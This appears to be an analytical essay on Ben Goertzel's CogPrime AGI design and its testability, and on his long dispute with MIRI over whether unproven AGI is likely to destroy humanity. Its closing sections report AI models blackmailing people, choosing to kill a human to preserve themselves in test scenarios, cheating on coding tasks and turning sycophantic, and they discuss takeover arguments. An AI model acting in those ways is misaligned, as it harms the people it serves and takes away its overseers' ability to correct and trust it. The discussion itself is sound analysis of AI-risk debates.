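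| Uncertain logic should use probability | Theory: arguments that probability is mathematically fundamental | Some AGI researchers, such as Pei Wang, reject the use of probability |
| Programs are a good way to store procedures | Small experiments: useful procedures had short programs in virtual worlds | Goertzel doubted that this held for fine finger movements |
| The system can represent goals as facts and divide attention among them | Small experiments with agents in a virtual world | Fairly simple cases only |
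| With ethical goals, an AGI could behave more ethically than any human | Theory: its motives would be more consistent than a person's | No CogPrime system was advanced enough to test |

The analogies are weaker than they look because Goertzel used them selectively. He counted CogPrime's resemblances to the brain in the design's favour, but justified its departures from the brain by appealing to the different strengths of computers. For instance, he thought that the brain contains nothing much like formal logic, but that logic suits machines because they are fast and exact. Each argument is reasonable on its own. But if a mismatch with the brain hardly counts against a design choice, then a match is only modest evidence for it.

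The experiments were small. In 2007 and 2008, OpenCog software controlled virtual dogs that learned behaviours by imitation and responded to simple commands. Goertzel said that their intelligence was not close to that of real dogs. He also reported significant evidence that MOSES did much better than genetic programming, an older method, on some kinds of problem. That evidence supports MOSES as a component, whether or not the rest of CogPrime works.

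Multiplying the probabilities of all 14 claims would be a mistake, because the conclusion doesn't depend on all of them. For example, CogPrime could still become an AGI if the claim about ethics were false. A more serious problem is that CogPrime could fail even if all 14 claims were true. The claim about synergy is only that it is important for the methods to be able to help one another. The conclusion also depends on CogPrime's methods doing this well enough, and Goertzel had only qualitative reasons to think they would.

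An outside review, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), nevertheless called CogPrime "the most promising route to reach AGI". It argued that CogPrime does roughly what AIXI does, and that AIXI has been mathematically proven to work. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by considering every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, so no real computer can run it. According to the review, CogPrime's use of PLN solves this problem. But a proof about an agent with unlimited computation cannot show that a rough substitute will work with limited computation, which is what is in doubt.

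### Why partial tests could not settle the question

Engineers usually test a complicated system in stages. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argued that this may not be possible with AGI. They imagined a system that reaches human level with all ten of its components, is dramatically impaired with eight, and may hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They expected the reality to be roughly similar, though less strict. Goertzel and Monroe repeated the point in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), arguing that a highly synergetic set of ten processes may contain no highly synergetic set of five.

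Goertzel and Wigmore then added a stronger supposition, that for any particular task, some much simpler program would do better than the unfinished AGI. They called this tricky cognitive synergy and thought it plausible because a component that must cooperate with nine others has to be more flexible than one made for a single job, which their own work on OpenCog had borne out. If they were right, a special-purpose program would be the easiest way to pass any test of partial progress, such as answering questions about a story or making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so neither a pass nor a failure would show whether a project was making progress towards AGI.

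Tests for the finished system were easier to suggest. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues, 2012) discussed goals such as passing for a human in conversation or graduating from a university. But Goertzel wrote that CogPrime would be hard to test in any meaningful way until nearly all of it worked together.

Claiming that a design will work only when complete protects it from weak early results, and Bayes's rule shows by how much. Suppose an observer gives each of two designs a 20% chance of leading to AGI, and both produce weak early results. The first is supposed to improve steadily as its builders add parts. The chance of weak results is 20% if the design would lead to AGI and 99% if it would not, so the observer's probability falls from 20% to about 5%. The second is supposed to work only when complete. The chance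 of weak results is then perhaps 95% even if the design would lead to AGI, so the probability falls only to about 19%.

The obvious objection is that the hypothesis also protects bad designs, because anybody whose system performs poorly can say that its abilities will appear when the last part is in place. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they wanted to avoid testing, and said they would love a rigorous measure to persuade sceptics and funders. There is no reason to doubt this, but the hypothesis protects bad designs whatever its supporters want. Goertzel and Wigmore also suggested that the hypothesis would explain why AGI researchers had found partial progress so hard to measure, but another possible explanation is that those researchers had made little progress.

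The hypothesis may be true. A bridge that is two-thirds built carries no traffic, and anyone who insisted that it carry traffic before it was finished would never get a bridge. But engineers trust a half-built bridge because they can calculate how the finished one will behave, and CogPrime lacked such a calculation.

The stronger part of the reply is that synergy should be detectable in an unfinished system, even one that performs badly overall. In the eight-step example, help from the other methods made the search about 390,000 times smaller. For a four-step problem, the factor would be 625. So if a team gave PLN harder and harder problems, with and without help from two or three other methods, the advantage from that help should grow rapidly. If it stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the design, long before anyone had built the whole system. The reply succeeds to the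 extent that people run such tests and say beforehand what result would count as failure.

Goertzel's plans didn't fit perfectly with the idea that ability appears only at the end. He proposed to teach and test CogPrime systems in a kind of preschool, on tasks such as stacking blocks, counting objects or guessing where somebody will look for a ball. He wrote that good performance in half of 14 areas of competence would mark very substantial progress, and in a quarter of them, interesting progress, which assumes fairly gradual improvement. He accepted that outsiders might suspect a system of being specialised for such tests, but thought his team could rely on the tests because it knew how its system worked.

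Goertzel expected to tune the finished system by experiment. In the comments on the 2011 essay, the AGI researcher Richard Loosemore replied that when behaviour depends so sensitively on details, tuning can reach a dead end where a slightly better system would need an entirely different mechanism, and "nobody has any idea why". He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had already found a region of designs where small changes bring small improvements. If he was right about the dead ends, even the failure of a complete CogPrime would not have settled whether the design could work, because its builders could not tell a bad design from a badly tuned one.

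### OpenCog and Hyperon since 2012

OpenCog did not grow into a complete CogPrime. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) introduced a successor to OpenCog, which they described as a mostly "from-the-ground-up" rewrite on similar principles. They called CogPrime the project's historical default model of the mind. They still considered the design perfectly applicable to the new software, but said it might change heavily as work continued.

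Hyperon has a new version of the AtomSpace and its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel said in an announcement by the ASI Alliance, a decentralised AI group he heads, that both now had fast, scalable versions but that the framework still needed work. In December 2025 an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported that Hyperon and an associated architecture called PRIMUS were supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics.

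More recently, Goertzel, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, presented OmegaClaw as the first product of the Hyperon research that an average person can chat with. It rebuilds the basic structure of OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as an agent, and uses the AtomSpace as its memory. If a language model supplies much of OmegaClaw's ability, a good conversation with it is little evidence for cognitive synergy.

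None of this is the test that Goertzel described in 2012, which required building a complete system and educating it for a long time. The delay counts somewhat against his view that only sustained engineering stood in the way. But he also complained that AGI research got very little money, and a plan has not been shown to fail if it never received the effort it required. The delay is hardly evidence about whether the finished system would have worked.

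### Perceptrons

The lack of theorems weakened Goertzel's argument. But theorems can also mislead readers who apply them to designs that the theorems do not cover. The best-known example in AI concerns the perceptron, an early neural network. Its output unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The perceptron learns by adjusting the weights.

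In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved what such networks cannot do. The simplest example is a task called XOR, in which the unit must output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0 the total is 0, and it must not exceed the threshold, so t ≥ 0. When only one input is 1 the total must exceed the threshold, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. Adding these gives

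w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t

So the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this, so training can't fix it.

Minsky and Papert's main theorems apply even to networks with an extra stage of fixed detectors, each of which looks at some of the points in a picture. Such a network can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector looks at every point. It can determine whether a figure is in one piece only if the detectors look at more points as the picture gets larger.

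These proofs are correct, but they apply to networks in which only the final stage learns. Adding a second layer solves XOR. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when the first is active and the second is not. People knew this in 1969, but nobody had a good way to train such a network. About deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers took the book as a case against neural networks in general. Research on them declined in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

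In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published experiments with backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight in every layer of a network contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Their networks learned XOR and several other tasks that a single-layer network cannot learn. They had no proof that the procedure would find good weights, and it could get stuck, though in practice it seldom did.

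Minsky and Papert replied, in a 1988 edition, that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones. The objection was fair, and it applies equally to Goertzel's simple cases. But with neural networks, researchers could answer it by training larger networks on harder problems, and over the next decades they did. In the autumn of 2012, as Goertzel was publishing his overview of CogPrime, a deep network in a large image recognition contest made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

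### Scaling as a design argument

The computer scientist Rich Sutton generalised from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. In each field, general methods based on search or learning, which kept improving as computers became faster, eventually worked better. Sutton concluded that people should stop building in their own ideas of how minds work.

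This is a heuristic argument from a handful of examples, and people can dispute what they show. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. For example, people designed the structure of the networks that won at vision so that they would recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. The lesson also doesn't clearly count for or against CogPrime. CogPrime's fixed division of memory resembles what Sutton warned against, but its methods are forms of search and learning, and cognitive synergy is a claim about how to keep them efficient on large problems. Sutton's essay is more useful for choosing which kinds of method to try than for predicting whether any one system will work.

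Papers on scaling laws made numerical predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes. They measured each model's loss, which is a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When model size and data grew in step with the computation C, they found that

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

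Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the trends held, and noted that they must eventually level off. Others have since derived similar laws from simplified models of the data, but developers had already spent heavily on the basis of the measurements.

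Part of the 2020 work soon turned out to be wrong. It implied that developers with ten times the computation should make a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that size and text should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same amount of computation.

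Developers also adopted individual parts of these networks without knowing why they worked. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google tested several new versions of one layer of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. He kept the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same, and compared how well the models predicted text and performed on language tasks. Several versions did better than the standard layer, and one of them became a common part of large language models. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the new versions' success to "divine benevolence". An unexplained improvement is less secure because nobody knows when it will stop, but developers could repeat the comparison at each new model size.

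The same measure had come up in 2011, when a reader asked Goertzel and Wigmore about the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text from Wikipedia. Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, because a program that predicts well can store likely text in fewer bits, so a language model's loss is in effect a measure of compression. Goertzel answered that moderate progress would come from minor tricks, that dramatic progress was extremely hard, and that there might be nothing feasible in between. He admitted that this was "pretty qualitative and hand-wavy". Over the following decade, language models improved at this task through many intermediate stages and became more useful as they did.

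Language models' abilities on particular tests could still appear suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the scoring often causes this. For example, if a five-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets about 3% of answers right, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets 59%. Somebody who looked only at complete answers would have seen almost no ability and then a large jump. An apparent threshold of the kind that Goertzel and Wigmore described can therefore be compatible with steady progress that a different measure could reveal.

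By late 2026, large neural networks had gone far beyond anything a CogPrime system had done. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president had suggested that AGI had arrived. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed results that AI systems had helped produce in ten days of November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but noted that human researchers still set the agenda.

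This is strong evidence for the bet on large networks and a great deal of computation, but weaker evidence that size alone was enough. Developers also improved their training methods, let models reason at length before answering, and gave them tools and memory. The gap between Astra's two scores came entirely from the software around the model.

The record also counts against one of Goertzel's premises. He wrote in 2012 that decades of experience strongly suggested that a single memory structure for everything could not lead to effective systems. Networks of one general type now handle language, programming and mathematics, although many also use external memory. The record doesn't show that CogPrime would have failed, since Goertzel always expected several routes to AGI. It also hasn't changed his mind about transformers. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he maintained that ChatGPT,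 though "genuinely amazing", was never an AGI architecture.

### Why experiments could correct some bets

In 1986 the case for training deep networks was as heuristic as the case for CogPrime, and weaker in one respect, because respected mathematicians had published an unfavourable judgement. The main difference was that researchers could test the whole design in a small neural network, then double its size and test it again. A system with only six of CogPrime's ten or so components is not a small version of the whole design, and according to Goertzel's own hypothesis, its performance reveals little about how the whole would perform.

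CogPrime's supporters could have reduced this difference by simplifying the environment instead of leaving out components. A team could put a simple version of every component into a very simple environment, remove one component at a time, and see whether performance collapses as the hypothesis predicts. It could then gradually make the environment more complex. Goertzel's virtual dogs and block-building agents were steps in this direction, but he used them mainly to develop the components that already existed.

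Using symbols and logic instead of neural networks did not cause the difficulty. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a purely symbolic program in 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public problems, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. These scores are far from showing general intelligence, but anyone can try to beat them and find out within hours whether they have.

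Neural network researchers could also measure loss, which changed long before any impressive ability appeared. By measuring it, Hoffmann and colleagues found the mistake in the earlier scaling law little more than two years after its publication, and Shazeer discovered that a change helped, though he didn't know why. Loss was easy to measure, and laboratories with no stake in a particular design could do so too. In 2012 there was no comparable measure of cognitive synergy. The inequality in Goertzel's later papers might have supplied one if somebody had measured it in a running system and published how it changed as problems grew.

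This kind of correction works only for claims that the number bears on. A falling loss shows that a network predicts text better, but people still have to argue that this leads to general intelligence. On that question, Goertzel and Wigmore's complaint about partial progress still largely holds. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post for Google DeepMind, Burnell and Kelly (2026) wrote that empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence are still lacking. The paper behind their post, which has the same title, found that existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

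## The dispute over AGI without a proof of safety

When Goertzel wrote on his blog in 2010 about OpenCog, his AGI project, many commenters told him that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped the project would fail. That October, he replied in his essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where he called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea".

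He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race. He attributed it to people at the Singularity Institute, whom he knew well. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute and was still one of its advisers, and it had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008. He agreed with them that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but rejected the claim that this was highly likely without a provably safe design.

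Goertzel took the matter up again in early 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) is mostly about rationality in general, which they discussed before turning to the Scary Idea.

### The four premises

In 2010 Goertzel had found no clear written argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from conversations and online material. It has four premises:

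1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, in what people call a hard takeoff, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design without provable friendliness is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

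Goertzel called this a heuristic argument and said it made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. That was generous, at least if the conclusion is near-certainty. If "fairly likely" means 70% and "highly likely" means 90%, multiplying them gives 63%. The total risk might be higher, since a disaster could also happen without a hard takeoff, but these premises do not make it "almost sure", as Goertzel also put it.

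He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. His main objection was that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it with care. If only one possible mind in a million is friendly, but the builders' methods favour friendly minds by a factor of a million, the odds are about even. The rarity of friendly minds is therefore only a prior, and the result also depends on how strongly the methods favour them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges objects that a similar argument would seem to rule out the autocorrect on a phone, which beats chance without checking every possible word.

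The best reply was to explain why the builders' methods would not favour friendly minds strongly enough. Kaj Sotala drafted such an explanation in March 2012, *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, but described it as still informal.

Goertzel disputed the fragility of value, saying that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust. But the premise is about very powerful systems whose goals leave something out. A city planner who forgets about noise will annoy some neighbourhoods, while a system that could rearrange the whole world might sacrifice anything its goals omitted for even a slight gain elsewhere. Human history is a poor test of this, because the people whose values changed all had human brains and limited power. Goertzel also described human value as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and expected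 an AGI to learn it by living among people. The real disagreement was over whether such teaching would work, and neither side had a system to try it on.

He thought a hard takeoff was possible, and later wrote an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". But he considered it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be gradual, which would give people time to study "artificial toddlers" and decide what to do next.

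Readers argued about this in the comments on a November 2010 forum post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). One suggested that most of the difficulty of AGI might come before the first working prototype, with rapid progress afterwards, and that researchers who struggled with the difficulties every day would find this hard to believe. Another answered that first prototypes usually achieve little, even for machine tools and computers, which people use to build better ones. The best response was that a human-level AGI, unlike any earlier prototype, would itself be a cheap researcher. This makes a takeoff plausible but does not show how much warning people would get.

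Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the probability of the last premise, and that it would depend on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. His opponents could reply that the experiments might come too late. Muehlhauser cited Steve Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI would tend to preserve its goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve the ones it has. Any mistake in the goals at takeoff could then become permanent. That is a good reason to get the goals right beforehand, but it doesn't show that mistakes are likely, since an AI would preserve good goals for the same reason.

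### What Goertzel asked for

Goertzel recalled that in 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. She told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of friendliness. He asked why, and she gave the argument about random minds. When he objected, she said that he must at least admit a non-zero risk, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had much the same argument with several others from the institute, including Yudkowsky. This is only his account, and Muehlhauser sympathised with him if it was accurate.

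Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or say that it was a common intuition among its members and admit that no rigorous argument existed.

Muehlhauser replied publicly the same day that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He did not call the idea an intuition. He planned to formalise the arguments for whatever he ended up believing and then write them up, which left open that he might change his mind. Goertzel suspected that no such argument for the Scary Idea existed. Members had often told him that he would find it implicit in Yudkowsky's many posts on the forum Less Wrong if he studied them for long enough. Muehlhauser said that this frustrated him too.

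They agreed on what "rigorous" should mean. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel several times that a clear rational argument need not be mathematical, and Goertzel accepted this. His model was the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which he found somewhat dull but precise. Muehlhauser wished that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written it ten years earlier. In analytic philosophy of this kind, the writer defines the terms, states each premise separately and derives the conclusion from the premises. The premises may still be uncertain, but a critic has to say which one is wrong.

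*What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked for the numbers behind the institute's priorities and a comparison with other threats to humanity. One reader replied that the numbers would be rough guesses and would only give opponents something to attack. The author answered that formulas would be enough if readers could put their own values into them. Carlsmith later provided something similar with his six premises. Goertzel commented that a formal version would leave the probability so uncertain that it would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. People's results from Carlsmith's premises differed widely, which suggests that Goertzel was largely right about the uncertainty.

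### From "almost certain" to "not impossible"

Muehlhauser suggested discussing *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper he had written with Salamon. One of its main claims was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. Goertzel replied that the word "could" made this claim almost obvious, and that people from the institute made far more extreme claims to him in person and by email.

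It is not dishonest to believe that disaster is almost certain but argue only that it is possible. The weaker claim is easier to defend and may be enough to justify caution. But there is a problem if the speaker wins agreement that disaster is possible and then keeps saying that it is almost certain.

The mere possibility of disaster is also not enough to settle whether to switch on an AGI. One commenter on the 2010 post said that the claim had only ever been that disaster was possible, that good engineers assume the worst, and that even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people. Another replied that if the same AGI had a 0.2% chance of saving humanity, this reasoning would make it just as wrong not to switch it on. A third said that this would not follow if further work could improve the odds. The argument therefore depends on how large the risks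 are and how much a delay would reduce them, not just on whether they are above zero.

Goertzel listed Bostrom among the people who rejected the Scary Idea. But a participant in the same discussion recalled that Bostrom put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 20% if people developed AI by 2100. Someone with that estimate would reject the claim that catastrophe is "almost certain" and still have good reason to be alarmed.

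### Possible in principle and likely in practice

That spring, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed two theses from Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Goertzel's usual example was a superintelligence that wanted to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

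He granted that the thesis might be true, but asked why anybody should care what is possible in principle. He proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that in practice a system's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system would also rely on other processes and would tend to drift away from stupid goals as it dealt with the world. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none for its side either, though it paid people to think about such questions full-time.

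Muehlhauser replied that he did not see why a system would judge its own goal stupid, since it would have reason to preserve that goal. His argument shows that such a system is coherent, but not that people are likely to build one. Goertzel had called calculating the digits of pi an unlikely goal for a superintelligence. One reader thought he was wrong even about humans, since some people happily spend their lives on pi. But those people also care about other things.

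Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi was not only possible but probably easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel complained that he gave no evidence for this. Bostrom gave a reason in *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines*, which appeared on Hot Air in 2014. He wrote that there is "nothing paradoxical" about an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He then argued that such an AI would be easier to create, because a programmer can easily measure how many digits of pi a computer has stored but not how far it has achieved human flourishing.

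This argument does support "likely", but it assumes that programmers write the AI's goal as a formula. Developers of language models mostly train a network on human text and then adjust its behaviour instead, so how easily a programmer could write a goal down is much weaker evidence of whether a model will acquire it.

The instrumental convergence thesis says that some intermediate aims, such as keeping one's goals unchanged, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that such aims exist but denied that agents were likely to pursue them unless a process like natural selection had produced the agents. Muehlhauser answered that a system intelligent enough to make plans would discover the aims, and would also look for ways around any rules meant to stop it from pursuing them. He seems to be right that this doesn't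 require natural selection.

But Goertzel also objected that "a wide range" of goals is not the same as nearly all feasible ones. Suppose that 90% of possible goals give a system reason to seek power, but that builders manage to choose from the other 10% three times out of four. Only a quarter of the systems they build would then have that reason. To predict what real systems will do, we need to know which goals their builders' methods tend to produce, and neither this argument nor the one about random minds shows that.

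Muehlhauser ended the discussion there, and Goertzel remarked that on both sides, including his own, intuition was much stronger than argument.

### Demands for a particular proof

In a comment on the second part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue, a critic of the institute wrote that there was no actual argument for the danger and that the burden of proof was on those who believed in it. Another commenter replied with the title of a 2010 essay by Yudkowsky, *You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof*.

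Yudkowsky argued that the absence of a proof counts against a claim only if we would expect the proof to exist were the claim true. For example, someone might reject evolution because there is no video of apes evolving into humans. The lack of a video would be strong evidence against evolution if we had cameras that could film the past. Without such cameras, there would be no video whether or not evolution happened, so its absence isn't evidence either way. Yudkowsky applied this argument to people who refused to take work on friendly AI seriously until they had seen a complete AGI.

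In 2012 nobody could have proved mathematically that AGI would destroy humanity, even if it was going to. If the chance that no proof would exist was 99.9% when the claim was true and 100% when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 0.999, so the lack of a proof is almost no evidence against the claim.

Goertzel, however, had asked for a clear argument in prose. Suppose there was a 60% chance that one of the institute's members would have published a satisfactory argument by 2012 if they had good reasons for the Scary Idea, and a 10% chance if they didn't, because clever people can sometimes make a bad case look good. The chance of finding no such argument is then 40% if they had good reasons and 90% if they didn't, a ratio of 0.44. A reader who was 50% confident that they had good reasons should drop to 31% after finding no such argument.

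Muehlhauser said he would love to write more but was busy running the institute. If lack of time made publication unlikely either way, say 15% with good reasons and 5% without, the ratio is 0.89 and the reader's confidence that the members had good reasons drops only to 47%. Both calculations concern only whether the members had good reasons, and the Scary Idea could be true even if they did not.

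Yudkowsky's reply works against people who want to see a hostile superintelligence before they worry about one, but it does little against Goertzel, who asked for arguments. Yudkowsky grants in the essay's title that Goertzel was entitled to them.

The same principle works in Goertzel's favor. The commenters on his blog wanted a proof that OpenCog was safe. In 2010 nobody could have supplied one even for a perfectly safe AGI, so the lack of a proof was no evidence that OpenCog was dangerous. Demanding a proof might still have been sensible as a precaution, but people would have needed other reasons to think the danger was serious.

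### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky's supporters eventually wrote their premises down. A reply to him published by Econlib (2016) could therefore address his numbered premises one at a time. It objected that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry about AGI, since no creature or group is automatically nice. It argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion required the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. It accepted this premise, but only because it expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose.

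In 2025 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *The Problem*, which comes close to what Goertzel had asked for in 2012. It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals persistently because long tasks require this, that developers cannot reliably give it the right goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". The same year, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding.

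Since 2010, the argument's central claim had shifted from random minds to training. Developers reward an AI's behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and produced people who enjoy junk food. Max Harms of MIRI, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, confirms that the book's main argument does not depend on how fast AI takes off. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask for a much better understanding of AI rather than a proof of safety. These changes make the argument stronger, because it now concerns the way people actually build AI.

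Goertzel's objection had hardly changed by 2025, when he again accused Yudkowsky, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, of leaping from "we can't totally rule it out" to "almost certainly". He also repeated that nobody would choose a mind at random. That no longer answers the main argument, but his further point that developers would start from some version of human values does address it.

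The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also thought the book far too confident. He multiplied five probabilities: 90% that people build such AI, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts it down after a warning, and 80% that it could then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. Harms accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy and of misreading the book, which argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. Harms thought a non-expert who became as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book would be making a mistake, since their own confidence came from years of looking for solutions and finding none. This means the book's argument still supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares hold, which was Goertzel's complaint in 2012.

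Other critics thought the argument was still unclear. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found premises that the book did not fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that AI safety had "no standard argument to respond to" and that the book came closest to providing one. They rejected the comparison with evolution because natural selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They compared training to upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

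Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could equally discount the friendliness of a colleague who brings cookies to the office, since the cookies might be poisoned. The comparison is not quite fair, because we know from long experience that colleagues very rarely poison cookies, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI.

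If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, they must also count good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose that serious misbehaviour in today's models has a probability of 95% if their theory is true and 60% if it is false. Observing it raises the odds of the theory by a factor of about 1.6, while not observing it would have cut them to an eighth. Harms believes that models do misbehave, but writes that even if everything seemed fine he would not believe them aligned, "because value is complex and fragile". Someone with a high enough prior could reasonably say this, but good behaviour should still have lowered their confidence.

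### Which premises now have experimental evidence

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they think support their theory. Barnett and colleagues report that these include Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, several models choosing to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic constructed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Some of these incidents occurred in experiments and others during public use.

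| Premise | Evidence by 2026 | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce aims that developers did not intend | Cheating on coding tasks; sycophancy | That such aims would persist in a superintelligence and be lethal |
| Capable systems tend to preserve themselves | Blackmail and killing in test scenarios | How often this would happen in ordinary use, and why |
| High intelligence does not ensure good values | Grok's antisemitism | Whether this remains true far above the human level |
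| Human value is fragile | Hardly any | Nearly all of it |
| Self-improvement will be sudden | Language models improved through many intermediate stages | What happens once AI does most AI research |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone | None | All of it |

The evidence on self-preservation weakens Goertzel's claim that such aims would need something like natural selection, since nobody bred these models to survive. But Barnett and colleagues observe that all the behaviour on the list is human rather than alien. A model might resist being shut down because shutdown would interfere with its task, as Bostrom's thesis predicts, or because it learned from human writing that characters fight for their lives. Testers can partly separate these explanations by telling a model that another system will finish its task after the shutdown. If it resists just as often, imitation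 is the better explanation. Either way, human-like motives are not very reassuring in a system far more powerful than any human.

Sycophancy is also ambiguous evidence. According to Harms, ChatGPT became sycophantic as a direct result of training on human approval. That fits Barnett and colleagues' view that training produces what it rewards, but it also supports MIRI's view that developers do not know how to reward what they want.

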